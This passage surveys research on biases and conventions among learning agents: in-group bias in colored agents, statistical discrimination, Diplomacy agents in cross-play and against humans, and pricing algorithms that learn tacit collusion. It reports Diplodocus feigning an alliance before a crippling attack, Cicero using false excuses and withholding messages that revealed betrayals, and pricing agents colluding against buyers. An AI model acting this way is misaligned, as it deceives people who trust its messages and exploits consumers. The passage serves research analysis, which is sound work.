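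The learner loses almost nothing by favoring one group, since that group is as good as any other, so it has little reason to find out that it is wrong about the rest. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in two online experiments with 2,404 people. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models also form such biases about invented groups, and that explicitly rewarding exploration reduces them.

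Past contact can create groups among agents that look alike. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) gave simulated foraging robots a memory of individual partners and made each robot's willingness to meet a partner again depend on their earlier interactions. In-group bias emerged without any group markers. Color is one way for unequal familiarity to affect a whole group, but robots that remember individuals can develop favorites without it.

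### Recognizing one bad partner

Köster and colleagues next asked whether their agents could tell individuals apart. They gave each agent a distinguishing pixel and made one agent in each group a worse partner. Interacting with this agent froze both partners for longer than the usual 16 steps. The length of the freeze varied between training runs, all of which used the 7:1 ratio. In the test, a copy of an agent that was no longer learning chose between the bad partner and an agent of the same color without a distinguishing pixel.

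Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the freeze was very long, and in neither group when it was short. At intermediate lengths, they avoided the bad partner more reliably in their own group than in the other. When the distinguishing pixel was made darker, agents needed a longer freeze to learn the difference.

The amount of practice explains the gap. At 7:1, an agent shares a game with a given insider eight times as often as with a given outsider. An agent needs many encounters to link one pixel to a modest loss, and it has far more of them with insiders. A severe loss is a strong enough signal for the agent to learn from its few encounters with outsiders.

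An agent that cannot recognize the bad outsider has to treat all outsiders alike. Suppose an interaction with a bad partner costs 96 frozen steps. An agent that can avoid the bad insider loses 16 steps per interaction with its own group. If it picks outsiders at random, it loses an average of

(7 × 16 + 96) / 8 = 26 steps.

This agent is now better off choosing partners from its own group, although the two groups are identical. Its low estimate of outsiders is correct on average but unfair to seven of the eight. Montrey and Shultz designed their agents to pool their memories of outsiders, but here the agent pooled them because it lacked experience.

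Training runs with a larger recognition gap also tended to produce a larger bias toward the agents' own color. The correlation was 0.63 with the brighter pixel and 0.58 with the darker one, across 13 runs each. This fits the explanation but does not establish it. The runs also differed in the length of the freeze, which could have affected both measures. The bias could also cause the recognition gap, because agents that avoid outsiders get less practice at telling them apart.

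### An unbiased agent among biased ones

An agent without the bias can still have more contact with its own group. Köster and colleagues trained agents only in games with four players of each color and no in-group server. They then put two red and two blue agents from this training into a game with two red and two blue agents from the ordinary 6:2 training, and switched off learning for all of them. The agents with balanced training still interacted more with their own color.

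This happens because it takes two agents to interact and either can start it. Suppose an unbiased red agent starts half of its interactions and divides them equally between red and blue partners. Others start the remaining half, and because they prefer their own color, 80 percent of these come from red agents. The share of its interactions that are with red partners is then

½ × 50% + ½ × 80% = 65%.

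The test with motionless partners is a better measure of bias than a count of who interacts with whom, because the count would make this agent look biased. Since the agents were not learning, the experiment does not show whether the uneven contact would eventually have made them biased. It probably would not have done so quickly, because they had already learned that both colors were equally rewarding. That reasoning would not apply to a new agent, which would lack that experience and would at first interact mostly with its own color.

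### When color predicts a partner's behavior

In these games, color carried no information about a partner until agents' unequal experience gave it some. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) studied a case where color does predict how useful a partner will be. Economists define statistical discrimination as judging people by a visible feature because it correlates with a quality that matters but cannot be observed. They distinguish this from discrimination based on a preference for one group.

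Their theoretical model uses a stag hunt, a game in which a player scores highest by cooperating with another cooperator but lowest by cooperating alone. The payoffs are R = 3 for mutual cooperation, T = P = 1 for defecting and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, so the difficulty is finding a partner who will cooperate.

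Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared four ways of choosing partners, each requiring more information than the last. An agent plays k rounds, and ρ is the probability that the first partner it chooses will cooperate.

An agent that goes only by color and never reacts to a partner's behavior earns

k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S).

An agent that also chooses by color, but leaves a partner that defects and stays with one that cooperates, earns

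kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ) × (R − S).

Here (1 − ρ)/ρ × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ) is the average number of rounds it spends with defectors, and each of them costs it R − S. An agent that uses color for its first choice, but meanwhile watches everyone else and picks a known cooperator from then on, earns

(k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S.

An agent that knows from the start who will cooperate earns kR.

The correlation between color and behavior affects ρ, the probability that an agent's partner cooperates. If half of all partners cooperate and color doesn't predict which ones, ρ is 0.5. If 80 percent of purple partners cooperate, an agent can raise ρ to 0.8 by choosing purple.

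| How the agent chooses | 2 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By color only | 3 | 12 | 19.2 |
| By color, but leaves defectors | 3.75 | 21.0 | 23.25 |
| By color once, then by watching others | 4.5 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| Knows who cooperates | 6 | 24 | 24 |

Over eight rounds, an agent that uses nothing but color gains 7.2 points when color is informative, while an agent that watches others gains only 0.9. Color matters most to agents that are worst at judging individuals, and it matters less when they have more rounds to judge them. The model also implies that an agent with no better information should always choose a partner of the more cooperative color, however small the difference.

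### The boat race

To test these predictions, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a game in which six players cross a river in three boats to reach apples. A boat needs two rowers, so players must pair up before each race. During the race, each player can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one square every three steps. Flailing moves the boat only 10 percent of the time and takes half a point from a partner who is paddling. A game has either two or eight races.

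Paddling is the better choice if enough of the other players also paddle. In an eight-race game with three paddlers and two flailers, a sixth player earns about 800 points by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge of four small squares. The color is easy to see and stays the same in all games. The badge identifies a player throughout one game but changes in the next. An agent can therefore use what it learns about a color in later games, but has to learn about individuals again in every game.

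Each learner trained with a community of 20 bots, agents that the researchers had trained to always paddle or always flail and then frozen. In every community, ten bots were purple and ten were teal, and ten paddled and ten flailed. Only the link between color and rowing differed. In one community, for example, eight purple bots and two teal bots paddled, while two purple bots and eight teal bots flailed. The eleven communities ranged from one where every purple bot flailed to one where every purple bot paddled.

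The learners used one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C or the more advanced V-MPO, with or without an LSTM. An LSTM is a network component that stores information from earlier steps, so an agent with one could remember which badge had belonged to a good rower. The researchers trained 44 learners with each of the four designs, one for every combination of color, community and game length.

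They then tested each learner in 50 games with bots it had never met, among which color and rowing were unrelated. An agent that still chose by color was applying a lesson from training that no longer held. To measure this, they counted how often it shared a boat with each type of bot and calculated a discrimination index. If PC and PD are the counts for purple cooperators and defectors, and TC and TD are the counts for teal ones, the index is

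|PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|.

The first two terms of the index measure how much the agent's choices depend on color, and the last two measure how much they depend on behavior. Suppose an agent shares a boat 20 times each with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and 5 times each with teal cooperators and teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it instead shared a boat 20 times with cooperators of each color and 5 times with defectors of each color, its index would be −30. In simulations, agents that chose only by color scored between 28 and 48 in 95 percent of cases, and agents that chose at random scored between −10 and 10.

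The trained agents had the following average scores.

| Memory | Races per game | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first, which suggests that they used some of what they had seen during the game. Agents also discriminated less in longer games, as the model predicts. But the averages combine agents from very different communities. Every agent from a strongly biased community had a positive score, and some came close to choosing by color alone.

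Memory helped less than Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected. In eight races, an agent has time to try all five of the other players and return to a good one. None of the designs did this consistently, even V-MPO with memory. They behaved most like the simplest agent in the model, which chooses partners only by color. The information they needed was on the screen, but learning to connect a badge with how its wearer rows is much harder than learning that purple is good.

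The agents also departed from the model by discriminating roughly in proportion to the bias of their training community, so even a slightly weaker correlation made them discriminate less. The model implies that even a slight correlation should lead agents to choose one color whenever possible. The researchers suggest that agents hedge because each game includes only five randomly drawn bots, and a weak correlation may not hold among them.

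This color discrimination need not favor an agent's own group. The researchers trained both purple and teal learners in every community, so a teal learner among cooperative purple bots had reason to prefer purple. The index would count that preference the same as a preference for teal. The boat race therefore shows how agents come to exclude good partners because of their color, but this behavior is in-group favoritism only when agents favor their own color.

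### How contact affects the two kinds of bias

Köster's red and blue agents and the boat racers both learned from rewards, but more contact would affect them differently. The red and blue agents had too little experience with outsiders, and more of it would have shown that both colors were equally good. In a biased boat-race community, more games with the same bots would only have confirmed that color predicts behavior. An agent there would need contact with a different community, or a better way to judge individuals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested their agents without letting them learn further, so it is unclear how quickly balanced contact would remove the bias.

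Contact can also fail because partners change their behavior to fit what others expect of them. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, using agents that gather wood and stone and sell them to a buyer that also learns. The buyer sees a seller's identity code and guesses which resource it has brought. The sale goes through only if the guess is right. When the codes were unrelated to skill, the buyer learned to predict individual sellers, and its guesses matched their skills 95 percent of the time.

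The researchers then made part of the code a group label. Half of the agents with a given label had the same skill, such as mining stone, and the rest were split evenly between the other two, chopping wood and building houses. The buyer could still have learned about each agent individually, but it learned the label faster. It began to expect stone from most members of a mining group, including those that were better at chopping wood.

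A wood chopper in that group earned more by bringing the stone that buyers expected. A chopper succeeds at gathering wood 75 percent of the time and stone 25 percent of the time, and it needs two units of either for a sale worth 1 point. Gathering and selling therefore takes an average of 2/0.75 + 1 ≈ 3.7 steps with wood and 2/0.25 + 1 = 9 steps with stone. But if the buyer always expects stone, wood earns nothing, so the chopper does best to bring stone. Each time it does, the buyer gets more evidence that the group consists of miners. Choppers in the group earned less than similar agents in the version without labels, while agents that fitted the label earned more.

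In a population of 30, the buyer still judged most of these misfits by their own skills, but its predictions followed the label more closely as the population grew. Learning about agents one by one takes longer in a larger population, while the label stays just as easy to learn.

Gelpí and colleagues then replaced the sellers, 20 percent at a time, with new ones whose skills had no connection to the label. The stereotype became stronger because the new sellers also learned to bring what the buyer expected, so contact with them did not correct the buyer's false belief. Finally, the researchers replaced the buyer with an untrained one, which learned the same stereotype from the sellers' behavior even though the groups no longer differed in skill.

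People given either role in a version of the task behaved much like the agents. Sellers increasingly brought the resource they were bad at gathering when the buyer expected it, and buyers relied on color. By the last stage, buyers overestimated the share of a group that had its supposed skill by an average of 19 percentage points. They had inferred a difference in ability from behavior that earlier buyers' expectations had caused.

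## Diplomacy: self-play agents in games with outsiders

In the experiments with colored agents, everyone could see who belonged to which group. Players of the board game Diplomacy cannot see who trained with whom, but an agent can still do very badly when it joins six agents from a different training run. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (later Meta) built several Diplomacy agents and tested them against one another and against people.

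Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 centers wins the whole point. If the game ends in a draw, the researchers usually divide the point according to the number of centers, C, that each player holds:

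score = C² / (sum of C² over all players).

For example, players who finish with 16, 10 and 8 centers get 61, 24 and 15 percent. The scores always add up to 100 percent, so seven equally good players average 14.3 percent each. Only one player can win outright, but players can hardly win without help from others.

In the version that most of these agents play, nobody may send messages. Players can communicate only through their moves.

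### Why support orders have to match

On each turn, all players write one order for each of their units and then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. An attacker needs one supporter to dislodge a lone defender.

Support works only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an army next to a province that Eve defends with one army. The attack then has these results.

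| | Bob moves in | Bob supports Alice's move |
|---|---|---|
| Alice moves in | Fails | Succeeds |
| Alice supports Bob's move | Succeeds | Fails |

Alice and Bob therefore have two plans that work, but they fail if they follow different plans. If they could attack any of three provinces, they would have six plans, and two strangers who each picked one at random would agree only one time in six. Agents that trained together may have a rule for such situations, for instance that the northern army always moves in. Once everyone follows the rule, no player can gain by abandoning it alone. The opposite rule can be just as stable in a different population.

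Conventions matter more in Diplomacy than in the game with ten levers, where a mismatch hurts both players equally and benefits nobody. If Alice and Bob fail to coordinate, Eve keeps the province. A player who cannot coordinate support with anyone is also an easy target for players who can.

### Learning with and without human games

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, an agent built on a neural network trained to imitate human moves in 46,148 online games. During play, SearchBot uses this network to list likely moves for all seven players. It then searches for an equilibrium among these moves, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network from the next turn on.

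The search uses regret matching. It repeatedly simulates the turn and records each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the player's current mix of actions. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the next simulation uses the first with 75 percent probability, the second with 25 percent probability and never the third.

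SearchBot had an average score of 26.6 percent in 116 anonymous games against humans on a popular Diplomacy website, where it ranked 17th of 901 players. Its conventions were evidently close enough to human ones for it to do well.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. DORA has two neural networks that start with random weights. A value network predicts each player's final score from the position on the board, and a proposal network suggests actions, each a complete set of orders for one player's units. On each turn of a training game, the proposal network suggests up to 50 actions for each player. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium among these actions, using the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. The players follow this equilibrium, apart from some random exploration. Afterward,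 the value network learns to predict the players' expected scores under the equilibrium, and the proposal network learns to suggest the actions that are most likely under it.

A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, so the proposal network might never suggest the best ones. DORA also tries variations on promising actions by changing the orders of a few neighboring units, and adds a variation to the list if it would do better.

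DORA trains by pure self-play, with the same two networks controlling all seven players, so it never meets an outsider in training. This did no harm in a two-player version of the game. A DORA agent trained for that version won 87 percent of the points in 26 games against five of that version's top human players. The opponent's identity hardly matters in that version, as in other two-player zero-sum games.

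### One agent among six copies of another

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues used a seven-player form of cross-play, in which one agent joins six copies of another. They also tested a hybrid agent that started from networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. During self-play, its candidate actions still came from a fixed model trained to imitate human play. The table shows the lone agent's average score.

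| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Hybrid | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

They also trained a second DORA the same way from a different random start. One DORA scored 7.5 percent among six copies of the other, and the score was 3.2 percent with the roles reversed.

A lone DORA among six SearchBots scored less than 14.3 percent, and so did a lone SearchBot among six DORAs. If either agent were simply stronger, it should have scored more than that. The same is true of DORA and the hybrid, and of the two DORA runs.

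A simple model shows how large the discrepancy is. Suppose each player's expected share of the point is proportional to its strength, and DORA is r times as strong as SearchBot. A lone DORA among six SearchBots then gets

r / (r + 6).

The lone DORA's score of 11.0 percent against six SearchBots implies that r is about 0.74. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs should then get 1 / (1 + 6 × 0.74), or about 18 percent, but it got 1.1 percent. In the test between two DORA runs, one run's score of 7.5 percent implies that the other should get about 26 percent in the reverse test, but it got 3.2 percent.

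Playing strength also affects the scores. The hybrid scored far above an equal share among SearchBots, while SearchBot scored almost nothing among hybrids, as one would expect if the hybrid is a much better player that still understands human conventions. DORA scored 22.8 percent among six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program that imitates humans, so a strong enough agent can do well among players whose conventions it does not share.

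The hybrid's training provides further evidence that self-play changes conventions. Its score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3 percent after 50,000 training updates to 28.4 percent after 300,000, and its score among six DipNets also fell. A version whose suggested actions could change during self-play scored 20.5 percent among SearchBots after 100,000 updates and 18.6 percent after 300,000. Longer training should normally make an agent stronger, so the scores most likely fell because the agent was moving away from how its human-like opponents played.

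### Why the scores do not show a preference for copies

DORA had no obvious way to favor its copies. Its networks receive the current position, the previous position and recent orders, but no information about which program controls which player. Copies could in principle recognize each other by their recent orders, as Knight and colleagues' finite state machines did by their opening moves. But DORA played no outsiders in training, so it had nothing to gain from recognizing a copy.

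The six DORAs are also rivals. When a SearchBot takes the seventh seat, they share 98.9 percent of the total score, so each averages 16.5 percent instead of the 14.3 percent it would average if another copy played instead. They gain from the outsider's failure, but each would gain just as much from another DORA's failure. Because the scores always add up to 100 percent, seven DORAs average 14.3 percent however they treat one another. Scores from one-versus-six games therefore cannot show whether DORA treats a copy better than it would treat an equally capable outsider.

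Conventions are a better explanation, though the tests do not isolate their effect. Giving SearchBot DORA's proposal network could teach it the conventions, since its search would then consider the moves that DORAs usually make. If it still scored about 1 percent, there would have to be another reason, such as poor judgment of the unusual positions that DORAs create.

Accurate prediction can help copies of an agent even if they follow human conventions. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to each play alone against six copies of an agent. Over 35 games against each agent, the experts' scores averaged 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against SearchBot's imitation network without search, and 5.7 percent against SearchBot itself. They played SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them most in those games.

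By the same scoring rule, SearchBot had averaged 30.9 percent in its games on the website. Under the simple model of strength, an average human from the site would therefore get about 6 percent among six SearchBots. The two champions did no better than that, although they were presumably much stronger than average, possibly because each SearchBot runs the same search on the same position and so predicts the other SearchBots more accurately than it predicts a human. With only 35 games, however, the champions may have been unlucky.

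### Training that stays close to human play

If self-play leads agents away from human conventions, the designer can make departures costly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this with an agent called Diplodocus. They trained a network to imitate human moves, and call the resulting policy τ the anchor. During its search, a player with policy π then maximizes

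expected score − λ × D(π, τ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(π, τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

D is zero if the player chooses every action exactly as often as humans do. It becomes large if the player often chooses actions that humans almost never choose. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, the policy that strikes the best balance chooses each action with a probability proportional to

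τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

Suppose humans attack from the north 90 percent of the time and from the south 10 percent, but attacking from the south would raise the player's expected score by 2 percentage points. The player's choice then depends on λ as follows.

| λ | How often the player attacks from the south |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.0001 | Practically always |

With a high λ, the player keeps to the human habit even though the alternative is slightly better. A large advantage can still outweigh the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the player would attack from the south 50% of the time if doing so raised its expected score by 22 points.

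Diplodocus mixes these values by drawing each player's λ at random during training, so the agent learns to deal both with players who follow human habits closely and with players who mostly maximize their score. The researchers trained two versions. Diplodocus-High drew λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low from 0.0001 and 0.1.

In an actual game, both versions model the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. But after the first turn they choose their own actions with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty for departing from human play is very small. The method therefore mainly keeps Diplodocus's predictions about other players realistic. Diplodocus still acts in its own interest, and the method does not make it imitate people or give weight to their scores.

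Starting from human play is not enough without the penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents in a population of eight others that had all learned from human games. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. An agent that began by imitating humans and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15 percent, hardly more than the 13 percent of a retrained DORA. It had lost most of the benefit of its human start and had also become worse at predicting human moves, whereas Diplodocus-High became stronger during training and still predicted them well.

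### A tournament with six humans in every game

The researchers then organized 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was, which kept them from ganging up on it. The researchers paid them by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude.

Four agents played 50 games each. One, BRBot, had learned the best response to six players who all imitate humans. Elo ratings estimate a player's strength, adjusted for the opponents and the starting country. The ranks include only participants who played at least five games, 43 in total counting the agents.

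| Agent | Average score | Elo rating | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament cannot establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is harder to attribute to luck, since it is almost three times its standard error. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, but this affected the whole tournament and seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

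DORA's score was close to an equal share, so the humans did not shut it out the way six DORAs shut out SearchBot. Three experts who reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them found its cooperation mostly poor. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do and did not account for vindictiveness. Another noted that it tended to attack too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Both mistakes are consistent with DORA having learned what to expect only from copies of itself.

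All three experts said they would most like to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents. But they disagreed about how well these agents cooperated. Their answers ranged from "low" to "very strong" for Diplodocus-High, and from "poor" to "good" for Diplodocus-Low. One expert preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable enough to exploit.

The tournament shows that training with human data can keep an agent from being an outsider among humans, but no human faced a majority of agents, so it does not show that such training protects outnumbered humans. Testing this would require games with, say, one human and six copies of Diplodocus. The human would understand the agents' conventions better than those of six DORAs, but would also face stronger players.

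In the tournament, the improvement lowered the human players' scores. The six humans in a game with DORA averaged 14.5 percent of the point each, compared with 12.2 percent in a game with Diplodocus-High. Because players compete for a single point, an agent that understands people better can use that understanding to take a larger share from them.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Meta's next agent, describes such a case in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior. Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. After an early move into Austrian territory, Diplodocus built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they did not need it. Human players use such moves to propose an alliance. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately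 launched a crippling attack. An agent that had not learned the human convention could not have gained an ally's trust this way.

### Cicero and its human allies

In the original game, players also negotiate in private between turns. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, an agent that plays this version, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers other players' intentions from their messages and writes its own messages to further its plans. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average.

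A later study came closer to testing favoritism directly, because humans and several copies of the agent played in the same games. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four humans each and let Cicero control all the other players. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

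The copies might have won so often because they cooperated with one another against the humans. To look for differences in how players treated each other, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that extracts promised moves from messages and checks whether the sender carried them out. They also recorded players' plans before each negotiation so they could count how often a suggestion changed the recipient's mind.

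| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero's record on promises and suggestions provides no good evidence that it favored its copies. It broke promises to humans slightly more often than promises to its copies (53 cases in 6,960 messages compared with 77 in 13,319), but chance could easily produce this difference. The program that flagged these cases is also unreliable, since only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. Cicero followed humans' suggestions slightly more often than those of its copies.

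Conversation does not seem to have helped copies much either. In 180 games between seven Ciceros, three could exchange messages while the other four stayed silent. Even the most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Cicero's victories over humans therefore probably owe more to its tactics than to alliances negotiated between its copies.

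The humans showed a clearer bias. They marked 5.3 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0 percent of their messages to other humans (45 messages). They also suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other humans' messages. The organizers had told the humans that some players were computers, and the humans became good at identifying which ones.

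This does not necessarily mean that the humans favored other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. Humans also followed other humans' suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's, but the humans' suggestions may have been better, since Cicero also followed them slightly more often than it followed suggestions from its copies.

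Cicero broke few promises but still planned attacks on its allies. Its designers had it write messages that matched its plans, because a player who lies often soon loses others' trust. A filter then removed messages that would harm its position. Zijlstra explains in Dharna and colleagues' collection that when Cicero planned to attack an ally, its possible messages revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing.

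After making a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero often apologized for not having seen the ally's message in time. It had presumably picked up this excuse from human players, who often use it after failing to reply. Allies frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, at least the first time. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program compares players' promises with their actions, so it cannot detect a betrayal by a player who stayed silent. Cicero may therefore have let down its human allies more often than the table suggests. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses Cicero's own estimates of reward to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

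Recent work on Diplomacy relies more on general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents software for testing any such model on the full game, mentions one agent, Richelieu, that improves through self-play. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote messages for situations taken from human games. Their negotiating tactics differed from people's, but further training on human messages brought them closer. Diplodocus stays near human play in a similar way, but in its moves rather than its messages. The models did not play against people, so the study does not show whether more human-like messages would make them better allies or only more convincing ones.

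## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Sellers in a market can all gain at once by keeping their prices high, unlike players in Diplomacy, who can gain only at one another's expense. The sellers' gains come from buyers, who make no moves in the game, so the sellers are the insiders and the buyers are the outsiders they exploit. Antitrust law generally prohibits collusion only when sellers have made an agreement, so economists have asked whether pricing programs can learn to collude without one.

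### Two sellers and a demand formula

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. Each unit costs 1 to make, and in every period both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A formula stands in for the buyers. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

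and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The second seller's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped, and the rest of the market buys nothing.

If the sellers met only once, competition would push both prices to about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit from 0.22 to 0.34 and the share of the market that buys nothing from 6 to 27 percent. But a seller earns even more by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. Here are one seller's profits at two of the possible prices.

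| | Other seller charges 1.93 | Other seller charges 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Charge 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the sellers play it over and over. They use Q-learning and remember only the two prices from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of prices, a seller keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. Let s be the previous pair of prices, a the price the seller now charges, π its profit and s′ the new pair. The seller then updates one estimate:

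new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. Suppose a seller's estimate for undercutting is 6.80. It cuts its price and earns 0.41, but the other seller also charges a low price, and the highest estimate for the resulting pair of prices is 6.00. The estimate for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.70. Trial and error can therefore teach a seller that a price cut costs more later than it earns now.

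The sellers choose prices at random at first, then do so 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million. Training ends when neither seller's preferred response to any pair of prices has changed for 100,000 periods. The sellers are not told to collude, cannot communicate and do not know the demand formula.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

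Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Over 1,000 training runs it averaged 0.85, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. Three sellers reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. Selfish learners thus sustained a kind of cooperation that the learners in Gifting achieved only with a reciprocating bot or a contract.

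### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers might have failed to discover that lower prices would earn them more. Economists reserve the word for high prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for such punishment by forcing one seller in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximized its immediate profit. Both sellers then followed their learned strategies.

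The other seller cut its price in response, and prices gradually returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the deviating seller's total discounted profit. After a small cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign of punishment, because they would not expect a system simply returning to its resting point to move further away first.

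They also trained sellers for which punishment could not work. Some had no memory of past prices, and others gave future profit little or no weight. These sellers' profit gains were small, not far above what the coarse price grid can produce by itself. This is good evidence that memory and patience matter, but it doesn't show that sellers with both deter every profitable way of undercutting.

### Long training and simple markets

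Training took 850,000 periods on average with a moderate amount of exploration. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices in the German retail gasoline market change about once an hour, so 850,000 periods would last 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their programs in simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusion much faster in the same market, but only in some runs.

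The market is also far simpler than a real one. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the profit gain fell only to between 0.70 and 0.80. It dropped below 0.60 when a seller entered and left the market at random, and undercutting was then profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning in particular. Data from real markets partly answer this objection. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German gas stations with one local competitor rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Since the software is proprietary, outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned to collude.

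### Deterrence or failed learning

A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged, so it may never learn what a lower price would have earned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites simulations in which such learners kept prices close to the monopoly level, while learners that also calculated the profit from prices they had not charged priced competitively. It warns that tests for punishment can miss high prices of this kind.

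*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) presents the most thorough challenge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched off learning and repeated the forced price cut. The same pattern appeared, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price, the other seller usually still cut its own, from an average of 1.78 to 1.51. In 89 percent of pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so high prices would return after any disturbance, not just a price cut.

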